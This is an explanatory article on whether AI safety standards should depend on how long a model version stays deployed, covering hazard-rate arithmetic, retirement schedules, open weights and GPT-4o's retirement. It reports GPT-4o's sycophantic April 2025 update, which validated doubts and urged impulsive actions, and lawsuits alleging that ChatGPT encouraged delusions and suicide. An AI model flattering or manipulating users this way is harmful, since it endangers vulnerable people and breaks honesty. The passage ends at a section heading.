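# Should safety requirements scale with how long an AI model stays deployed?

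## Yearly risk, lifetime risk and the life of a model

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Before releasing a model, developers usually test what it can do, for example whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous pathogen, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision depends mostly on how capable the model is and how well its safeguards hold. It depends less on how long people will keep using the model, and there is no agreement on how much that should matter.

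Suppose two models are equally dangerous on any given day, but the company behind the first withdraws it after a year, while the second stays usable for as long as anyone wants to run it. The second model has many more days on which something could go wrong, and nobody could test at release for the conditions on most of those days. Whether both models should meet the same safety standard depends partly on whether the standard is meant to limit the danger at any one time or the total danger from first use to last.

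### The stages of a version's life

"Lifetime" here means the lifetime of a model version, which is one fixed set of trained weights that a company offers under a distinct name or dated identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Developers also call this a snapshot. A product name can cover several snapshots, so the name "GPT-4o" can stay in use after any one of them is retired.

A version's life begins with its release. Deprecation is the provider's announcement that it will withdraw the version, which keeps working for the time being. Retirement is the date on which the provider stops serving it. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown" in its developer documentation, and sorts its models into active, deprecated and shutdown. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's public schedule, has an extra "legacy" stage between active and deprecated, for models that no longer receive updates.

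OpenAI gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. These periods let customers move their software to a replacement, but also keep a version in use for longer after the company has decided to drop it. Anthropic deprecated most of its past models around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

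A model version's deployment lifetime runs from its release until nobody can use it, which can be after its retirement date. Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models on their own platforms, with their own retirement schedules. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date. A version can also remain in one product after being removed from another. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from the ChatGPT app in February 2026, but it is scheduled to keep a GPT-5 snapshot available until 11 December 2026 through its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

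### Hosted models and open weights

In all these cases the weights stay on computers that the provider or its partners control, and users send requests and get answers back. If a model hosted this way turns out to be harmful, the provider can change it or switch it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

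OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues count more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, modify it and pass it on. A developer can do little after release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can find the weights elsewhere or keep them on a disk. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody switch to it.

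The same survey arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale of seven levels, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their code and training data. Making the weights available for download affects the length of a model's life far more than any other step on that scale, because after it nobody can set an end date. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional", since a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their example of a cautious release is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through an API. It could still have withdrawn the model at either stage, and it published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete.

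Theft could also take a hosted model out of its developer's control, without any decision to release it. A retirement date would then do little to limit how long the model is used. No confirmed public case of stolen weights was known as of December 2025, according to the survey.

A developer cannot correct a mistake after an open release, so the checks before release matter more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about every action a developer takes before publishing weights. But current practice falls short. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found that existing evaluation methods mostly assume a closed model, and that only one family met all four criteria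 they propose for open models.

### From a yearly rate to a lifetime risk

The hazard rate is the chance of a specified harm per unit of time, given that the harm has not yet happened. The harm must be specified because the rate for "someone uses the model in an attack that kills a thousand people" is unrelated to the rate for "a user gets bad medical advice". Lifetime risk is the chance that the harm happens at least once during the model's deployment.

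If the hazard rate stays constant, a standard formula from reliability engineering connects the two. Engineers use it for parts that fail at random rather than from wear. For a lifetime of T years,

P(T) = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

where exp is the exponential function. To see where this comes from, cut the lifetime into many short intervals. In each one the chance that nothing happens is slightly below 1. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these numbers, and as the intervals become shorter that product approaches exp(−rate × T). Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the harm happens at least once.

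When rate × T is small, the result is almost exactly rate × T, so doubling the lifetime nearly doubles the risk. For larger values, multiplying overstates the risk. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, works through a failure rate of 0.01 per hour over 100 hours. Multiplying these gives a 100% chance of failure, while the formula gives 63%.

Suppose the hazard rate for some serious harm is 0.1% a year, a number invented for illustration. The risk is then 0.10% over one year, about 0.34% over 3.4 years, which is a long life for a hosted model, and about 1.0% over ten years.

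A regulator can also start from a limit on lifetime risk and work out the yearly rate a model may have. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, again an invented figure. A model that stays in use for one year may have a rate of 0.1% a year, but one that stays in use for ten years may have only 0.01% a year, so it has to be ten times safer each day.

| Deployment lifetime | Lifetime risk at 0.1% a year | Highest yearly rate under a lifetime limit of 0.1% |
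|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 3.4 years | 0.34% | 0.029% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 0.002% |

The table does not cover models that stay deployed indefinitely. At any constant rate above zero, the lifetime risk approaches 100% as the lifetime grows, and the permitted rate approaches zero. Taken literally, a lifetime limit would therefore rule out every open-weight model with a constant hazard rate, however low. Applying such a limit to open weights requires either picking a cut-off date or arguing that the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep the lifetime risk within the limit.

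A risk limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a period. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask developers to show that the probability of catastrophe during a "deployment window", the stated period of operation, is below an acceptable threshold, and they give 0.1% as an example. That threshold allows ten times as much risk per year with a one-year window as with a ten-year window.

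One of the formula's two weak points is that it assumes a constant rate. Whether an unchanged model becomes more or less dangerous as it ages is an empirical question. NIST's handbook suggests handling changing rates by treating each week or month as having its own constant rate and joining the pieces together.

The other is easier to miss. A figure like "0.1% a year" can describe a danger that recurs every year, or it can describe the tester's doubt about whether the model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous ability which the tests missed, and would cause the harm at a rate of 10% a year, and a 99% chance that it poses no such danger. (These numbers are also invented.) The risk in the first year is about 0.1%, as before. But after ten years the total risk is only about 0.63%, and it can never exceed 1%, because a harmless model stays harmless however long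 people use it. A long lifetime adds less to the risk when more of the estimate reflects this kind of doubt.

### Exposure and calendar time

It is also unclear whether T should measure calendar time or exposure, meaning how much people use a model, how many people use it and what they use it for. Exposure can be completely unrelated to calendar time. A model that receives no requests does no harm on its server, however long it stays there.

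As a made-up example, suppose a specialised model has 20,000 users for ten years and a chatbot model has 400 million users for six months. The specialised model accumulates 200,000 user-years and the chatbot model accumulates 200 million. The chatbot model has a thousand times the exposure even though it is deployed for one twentieth as long.

GPT-5 is an example of the second case. It launched in August 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT about six months later, on 13 February 2026, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. That same month OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that gives the latest figure as above 1.2 billion. The February figure covers every version in the app, and newer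 ones had taken over much of the traffic by then, so GPT-5's own audience is a guess, but hundreds of millions seems fair. Exposure can also fall while a version is still available. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its removal from ChatGPT in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*.

The formula could use exposure instead of years, with a rate per user-year or per million requests. That works well for harms that arise user by user, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions, because more users mean more chances of harm. But when a harm needs a single capable attacker, another hundred million people asking for recipes hardly change the odds. The risk then depends on whether the attacker can get access to the model and for how long, so calendar time matters again. With open weights, one attacker's work can also spread. Tse and colleagues point out that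 a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

A host can measure exposure by counting requests, but the developer of an open-weight model can count downloads at best, and a download may lead to a million uses or to none. Time since release is a crude substitute that anyone can check. Neither usage nor time makes risk a fixed property of the weights. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as arising between a system and its surroundings, so the same model can become riskier or safer when its deployment conditions change.

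### The case for scaling and the case against

One reason to hold longer-lived models to stricter standards is that, as calculated above, a model used for ten years is about ten times as likely to cause the harm as a model used for one, at the same yearly rate. Another is that testers can only use the tools and attack methods of the day, so their results become less reliable the longer the model stays in use. The provider of a hosted model can test it again, and Clymer and colleagues would require a reassessment whenever a developer wants to extend the deployment window. With open weights, nobody can refuse the extension. Tse and colleagues conclude that danger thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. This only partly supports stricter standards for longer-lived models, because their main reasons would apply even if every copy vanished after a year: users can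 remove the safeguards, and developers cannot choose who gets access.

One argument against scaling requirements with deployment time is that a yearly limit already accounts for time. A second year of use brings another year of risk but also another year of benefit, and if that exchange was acceptable in the first year, it is not obvious why repeating it should be worse. A retired model's replacement also carries risk. Ten successive versions, each used for one year at a risk of 0.1% a year, add up to the same 1.0% over the decade as one version used for all ten years. A rule applied to each version separately would pass all ten and fail the single one, though the public faces the same risk. Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn about this kind of accumulation across successive releases. The report uses the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds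 to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Very old models are less worrying by this measure, because once stronger ones are freely available, ten-year-old weights may add almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

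## How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep model versions in service

A developer who wanted to match safety requirements to a model version's lifetime would have to estimate that lifetime before release. The obvious evidence is how long earlier versions lasted, which anyone can calculate for Anthropic and OpenAI because both publish their retirement dates.

### Fifteen versions from release to retirement

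The table below shows how many days each version was available in its company's API. Retirement dates come from Anthropic's current retirement schedule and OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Most release dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and OpenAI's *Changelog*. Release dates for older versions come from a list in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026), compiled from the providers' own records.

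The date in a version's identifier does not reliably match its release date. Claude Opus 4.5's identifier, claude-opus-4-5-20251101, is dated 1 November 2025, but Anthropic launched the model on 24 November. The table gives only the month for Claude Haiku 3 because the date in its identifier, 7 March 2024, is several days before the public launch.

| Version | Released | Retired | Days in service |
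|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5-preview | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 137 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 14 Jan 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 360 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024 version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 371 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 424 |
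| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 4 Nov 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 472 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 675 |
| Claude 2.0 | 11 Jul 2023 | 21 Jul 2025 | 741 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | about 770 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 1,108 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 1,228 |

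The median version stayed in service for 427 days, or about 14 months. GPT-4-0613 lasted the longest, at about 3.4 years, nine times as long as GPT-4.5-preview, the shortest-lived version.

This selected sample favours well-known text models and deliberately includes some extreme cases. It also underrepresents long lifetimes among recent releases, because a version appears only once it has an end date. GPT-5.2-Codex came out in January 2026, so it could appear in the table only if it had a short service life. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, is missing because it still has no retirement date. GPT-4's three years and GPT-5's sixteen months are therefore not enough on their own to show that lifetimes are falling sharply.

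The difference between the companies is easier to trust. Anthropic has retired, or set a retirement date for, eight versions released from October 2024 onwards (the seven in the table and Claude Sonnet 4, which has the same dates as Opus 4). Their time in service ranges from 360 to 472 days, compared with 137 to 1,228 days for the six OpenAI versions in the table.

The kind of model explains part of the variation in how long OpenAI keeps versions in service. GPT-4.5-preview was a preview, and OpenAI announced its withdrawal 46 days after launch. GPT-5.2-Codex was a specialised variant for programming. But the kind of model does not explain GPT-4-0314's time in service. In June 2023, when that version was three months old, OpenAI announced that it would retire it in June 2024 at the earliest. OpenAI then kept it running until March 2026, so the version was under notice of retirement for more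 than nine tenths of its time in service.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic promises not to retire each new model before a set date, about a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, launched on 9 November 2026, and Anthropic will keep it in service until at least 9 November 2027.

An older copy of the schedule, from October 2025, shows how well these promises have held. Seven of the versions that Anthropic then listed as active have since retired, none of them early. Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 went on the first permitted day. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lasted 32 days longer than promised, Sonnet 4.5 62 days, Haiku 3.5 120 days and Haiku 3 409 days. (Sonnet 3.7 managed only 360 days because Anthropic counted its year from the date in the identifier, five days before the launch.)

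Anthropic also promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It used to give longer notice, about six months each for Claude 2.0 and Claude Opus 3. Since December 2025 it has announced seven retirements, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. It deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026, one day short of a year after its release.

OpenAI does not normally set an end date for a model at release. Customers can rely only on its notice periods, which are normally six months, or three for specialised variants. GPT-4-0613 and GPT-5 got six months' notice, and GPT-5.2-Codex got three. GPT-4.1 also got only three, although it was a generally available model. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut it down on 14 January 2027. Two snapshots of GPT-4o got the same notice. OpenAI gives no reason on the page, so it is unclear whether it was using its exception for safety and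 compliance or did not apply the six-month rule. Three months is still much longer than the three days OpenAI gave users of its first Codex models in March 2023.

OpenAI can shorten its notice period if someone discovers that a model is dangerous, and then promises only as much notice as is "reasonably possible". Anthropic mentions no such exception in its schedule. This exception matters more for safety than the notice periods do. A long notice period does no harm for most old models, but six more months would be a long time to keep a dangerous one in service.

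Outside events can prevent either company from keeping its promises. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It then suspended access to both under a US government directive and restored it on 1 July. A customer who had planned on at least one year of service would have lost access for part of the first month.

For ordinary retirements, Anthropic cites the work of maintaining old models and a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI has cited reliability, falling use and the wish to make choosing a model easier. Neither company gives a danger in the old version as the reason for any retirement in the table, so a model's lifetime is currently a poor guide to how risky its developer thinks it is. If developers keep versions in service because of demand, the versions that last longest may also have many users, and both longer use and more users would increase their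 exposure.

### Service after the retirement date

A retirement date applies only to the platforms it covers. Anthropic's dates cover its own API and the cloud services it operates, including the one on Microsoft Foundry, but not those run by Amazon and Google. When Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5 from its API in February 2026, the model was still available from both Amazon and Google, so the 472 days in the table are a minimum for that version. OpenAI's models could also remain available elsewhere after OpenAI retires them, because it has offered models through Amazon Bedrock since June 2026.

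OpenAI can also keep a version running longer on dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for one customer. The public schedule doesn't show whether a given model is still running this way. Similarly, when Anthropic retired Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, it invited researchers to apply for continued access.

Fine-tuned copies can also outlast the original. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, which produces new weights that keep most of the old model's abilities. OpenAI shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in September 2024 but let customers keep using models they had fine-tuned from it. Those models reached their shutdown date in October 2026, about 25 months later. OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned versions at the same time as the model they came from.

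This remaining access complicates defining a version's deployment lifetime as the time until nobody can use it. By that definition, Claude Opus 3 is still deployed if one researcher has access. But its exposure is tiny compared with when anyone with a credit card could use it, and Anthropic knows who the remaining users are. A safety rule based on lifetime would have to state whether it counts to the end of general sale, the end of access on every cloud platform, or the last request anyone can send. These dates differ for Haiku 3.5. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights even after the last of these dates.

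### How long people go on using a model

The dates so far measure how long a model is available. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) instead measured how long scientists use large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. It followed 62 models through 108,514 citing papers published between 2019 and 2025.

Many papers cite a model without using it, so another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, processed the sentences around each citation and classified whether the authors had used the cited model in their method or only mentioned it. It identified 22,504 papers as using a model they cited. Checked against sentences that people had labelled, it wrongly counted a mention as use 6% of the time and found only about 58% of the real uses. Trišović argues that the missed uses matter little because they lower the whole curve without much changing its shape.

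For each model, Trišović then counted the papers using it in each year and divided each count by the model's highest yearly count. This puts famous and obscure models on the same scale. A curve fitted to these points usually rises, peaks and falls. The model's lifespan is how long the curve stays at or above half its peak.

Lifespans fell 23% with each later year of release. If that rate holds, a model released in 2023 has about 35% of the lifespan of one released in 2019. The peak also came sooner, after about 4 years for 2019 models and 1.5 years for 2023 models. Release year predicted lifespan better than model size, design or whether the weights were open.

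The 23% figure may not apply directly to deployment lifetimes. The study covers only scientific use, mostly in English-language papers that are free to read. Hospitals, games companies and criminals may keep a model for more or less time than universities do. The data are also yearly, so a model released in 2023 has only three data points, the minimum for fitting a curve of this shape. The date at which use falls below half may be a projection rather than an observation.

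Trišović also left out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025. This is hard to avoid because their peaks are unknown, but it removes some of the models that may last longest. As a rough indication of the effect, the yearly shortening in the time to reach the peak dropped from 27% to 18% when Trišović kept only models with at least four years of data. Trišović takes the remaining trend as evidence that the shortening is not an artefact of the short observation period, though its size is less certain than the headline figure of 27% suggests.

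In the study's breakdown of lifespans, 47 of 49 models had open weights. No company could retire them, and nearly all can still be downloaded and run today, but scientists moved on anyway. An open-weight model can therefore stay deployed indefinitely, even if most of its scientific use occurs within a few years. This supports measuring exposure as well as calendar time, at least for harms that grow with ordinary use. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because a model that has lost half of its scientific users is still as available to an attacker as before.

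### Dependence on old versions

Dong and colleagues found that science has come to depend on model versions that providers are retiring. They examined 74,029 papers on language processing published between 2018 and 2026, and used a language model to extract the name of every model that each paper ran. A manual check of 100 papers found that the extraction was 94.6% accurate. They then matched the names to the providers' retirement records as of 24 June 2026.

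Of these papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, "closed" meaning that the weights are not public. Among those 20,575:

- 71.6% used at least one version that the provider had since deprecated (a figure that includes versions already shut down).
- 34.3% used at least one that the provider had shut down.
- 1,348 papers, or about 6.6%, had lost every closed model they used.

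Nobody can repeat the experiments in that last group through an official service. The second figure must be higher by now. GPT-4 appears in 6,513 of the papers and was still partly in service in June, but its last widely used snapshots reached their shutdown date in October.

The percentages are approximate, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot. Where a paper says only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues assigned it the retirement dates of the whole GPT-4 line, which may be wrong for the snapshot the paper used. They call their totals lower bounds because they could not match many vaguer names, such as plain "ChatGPT", to any version. Papers also depend on models differently than businesses do, since losing a model prevents others from checking a finished paper's result but can stop a business's product from working.

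That second kind appears in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum about a long list of coming shutdowns. One developer objected that many users had spent a disproportionate amount of time fine-tuning models that OpenAI was about to remove. Another pointed to complaints that the replacement for a speech model did not follow instructions properly, so some users still needed the old one. A third said the shutdowns would push them towards Mistral, a French developer, or towards Chinese or open-source models that would remain available.

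A forum thread attracts people with complaints, so it cannot show how common such moves are. But the last comment suggests a problem with any rule that rewards short lifetimes. Suppose a regulator set easier safety requirements for hosted models that retire within a year. Some customers who need stability would then have a reason to switch to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Dong and colleagues themselves suggest naming such models as substitutes when scientists publish work based on a closed model. A short lifetime lowers the risk from one version, but the total effect depends on what its users switch to.

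Customers' dependence on a model also gives companies a reason to delay retiring it. OpenAI does not explain why GPT-4-0314 stayed in service 21 months past its earliest retirement date, but one plausible reason is that customers had built products on it.

### Predicting a lifetime on release day

The eight Anthropic versions released since October 2024 that now have an end date all have service lives of 12 to 16 months, give or take a few days, so a forecast of that range at release would have been right for each. The small, cheap Haiku models are the most likely to break this pattern. Haiku 3 lasted more than two years, and Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026 without any announcement. Anthropic must still give 60 days' notice before retiring Haiku 4.5, so it will outlast all eight.

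How long OpenAI keeps a model in service is harder to predict. The kind of model gives some indication, since previews and specialised variants can be retired quickly, but service times for the general models in the table range from 491 to 1,228 days. Announced shutdown dates can also change. A developer in the forum thread noted that codex-mini-latest, due to shut down on 16 January 2026, was still working on 20 January, and OpenAI's schedule now lists the shutdown date as 12 February.

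Google seems to have gone further than Anthropic or OpenAI in fixing a model's lifetime in advance. According to records compiled by Dong and colleagues, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and announced its deprecation on the same day, 17 June 2025, with shutdown set for 16 October 2026, a planned lifetime of 486 days. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Flash are the same. Google can still postpone a shutdown, but an assessor can use the planned lifetime as a starting estimate.

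How much these errors matter depends on their size compared with the other unknowns. At the invented hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the lifetime risk of Anthropic's eight recent versions ranges from about 0.10% for the shortest-lived to 0.13% for the longest-lived. Nobody can estimate the hazard rate of a rare catastrophe nearly that precisely, so a better forecast of the retirement date would add almost nothing for these versions. Across OpenAI's six versions, the range at the same rate is 0.04% to 0.34%. An assessor who had assumed that GPT-4-0613 would stay in service for one year would have understated its lifetime risk by a factor of more than three.

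Customers want to know how long a model will certainly be available, so Anthropic and OpenAI promise minimums, such as the earliest retirement date or the shortest notice they will give. An assessor who accepts a risk for one year needs a guaranteed date by which the version will be retired. Neither company offers one on release day, although both could, since they control the servers. To be reliable, such a date would also have to bind Amazon, Google and any customer with dedicated capacity.

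## GPT-4o and its staged retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has been withdrawing it in stages since August 2025. It brought the model back after users protested, and families of people who had died sued the company over it. The last general-purpose versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. The public evidence about GPT-4o, which stayed in service longer than OpenAI had planned, is unusually detailed.

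### From release to the last API versions

GPT-4o handled text, audio and images in a single neural network and became the default model for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. In the first year, OpenAI made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, each involving new training.

One of these updates reached all users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's release process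 included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but people in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. Many users objected. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. By 12 August all paying users had it again, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

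OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations with Business, Enterprise or Edu plans could still use it in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT tailored to a task) until 3 April.

The API followed its own timetable, with a different date for almost every version.

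| Form of GPT-4o | Who could use it | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| Default model in ChatGPT | All users | 7 August 2025 |
| Optional model in ChatGPT | Paying users | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, a text-only chat version | API customers | 16 or 17 February 2026 (sources differ) |
| Custom GPTs | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | 3 April 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | API customers | 23 October 2026 |
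| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | API customers | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire the May 2024 version (Digital Matters, *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23*, 2026). *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the October shutdown went ahead on the planned day. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (Digital Matters, 2026) still listed the January date on 4 December 2026. Some speech models with "GPT-4o" in their names will run a little longer, until 20 January or 26 February 2027. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's voice mode uses a similar base model to the text version but is a different model.

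The three dated API versions will have lasted 26 to 29 months, counting from the dates in their identifiers. Most of the exposure came well before the end of that period. GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT for the first 15 months, then an option for paying users for six. After that, it was available almost entirely through other companies' software.

### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

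The first lawsuits over GPT-4o date from August and November 2025. The plaintiffs in seven of them asked a California court to coordinate their cases with an eighth, so that one judge could manage the preparation for trial. Five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and three concern people who survived. In their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs state that all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025.

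The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT caused delusions, suicidal thoughts and, in five cases, death. They blame design features such as its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner and heightened sycophancy, and they accuse OpenAI of releasing it without reasonable testing or warnings. In one suit, over the death of a 23-year-old, the plaintiffs say the harm began when OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-4o, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

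The court granted the petition on 3 February 2026, coordinating twelve suits. OpenAI supported the coordination, which did not decide whether the claims are true. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a parallel federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. His ruling concerned the federal case's overlap with the state cases.

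More suits followed after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking and led to a suicide attempt. The news site that reported the case tagged the story as being about GPT-4o (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, the plaintiffs say several months of use led to psychosis. By 1 December the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

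These later filings do not show that GPT-4o kept causing harm after its retirement, because people often sue long after the events. Tech Justice Law's announcement of its three cases does not give the dates of use or the model version. However, Tech Justice Law expects the cases to join the coordinated proceeding, which it describes as about GPT-4o's design and deployment.

Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, but also medical and tax advice, children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Most of these complaints have little to do with a particular model version.

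Courts have apparently made only procedural rulings on GPT-4o so far. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Causation will be hard to establish from the number of cases alone, because some of the hundreds of millions of users would have become psychotic or died by suicide whichever chatbot they used, and people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. The chat logs in each case will probably matter more than the number of cases.

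### The 0.1% who stayed

Before GPT-4o's final removal, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Based on ChatGPT's audience in February 2026, that was about 900,000 people, or fewer if the percentage covers only users active on a given day. The figure is partly a result of who had access, since free users could not choose GPT-4o.

For comparison, ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time of the April 2025 update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If all of them had used the sycophantic version on each of the roughly four days it was available, they would have accumulated 2 billion user-days. The remaining 900,000 users would need about six years to reach the same total. Both numbers are on the high side, but a widely used version can still accumulate a lot of exposure before anyone could reasonably retire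 it.

The risk to each remaining user can rise even as a model loses users and causes less harm in total. As an example with invented numbers, suppose GPT-4o once had 100 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of being seriously harmed by it. That gives 100 expected cases a year. If only 0.1% of the users remain and they face the same risk, the expected number is 0.1 a year. If they are 50 times as vulnerable as the average original user, it is 5 a year, which is 95% below the original total even though each remaining user faces 50 times the original average risk.

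The total would stay at 100 only if the remaining users were 1,000 times as vulnerable as the average original user, which would mean they had carried all of the risk from the beginning. A regulator who limits total harm could therefore be fairly relaxed about an old model with few users, but a regulator who limits the risk to any individual could not.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how vulnerable the remaining users were, but there are reasons to suspect that they differed from the average user. Users who organised under the hashtag #Keep4o praised the model's emotional responsiveness, and VentureBeat cites reporting by *The New York Times* on people who used it as a romantic partner or their main source of comfort. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* quotes an August 2025 post in which Altman described some people's attachment to particular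 models as different from and stronger than earlier attachments to technology.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". Roon saw the campaign to keep the model as a symptom of this, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

But people can be attached to a model without being at any special risk, for example because they prefer its prose style or have a novel half finished with it. OpenAI says that the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back needed time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on it for creative collaboration and roleplay as well as emotional nuance.

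The lawsuits do not settle the matter either. The first eight concern harms between April and early November 2025, and GPT-4o was still the default model for the first four of those seven months. They are therefore mostly evidence about what may have happened to vulnerable people within a huge general audience. To learn about the people who stayed with GPT-4o, OpenAI could compare how often signs of crisis appeared in their conversations and in those of similar subscribers who had switched. It did not publish such a comparison with its retirement announcements.

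### How users extended its life

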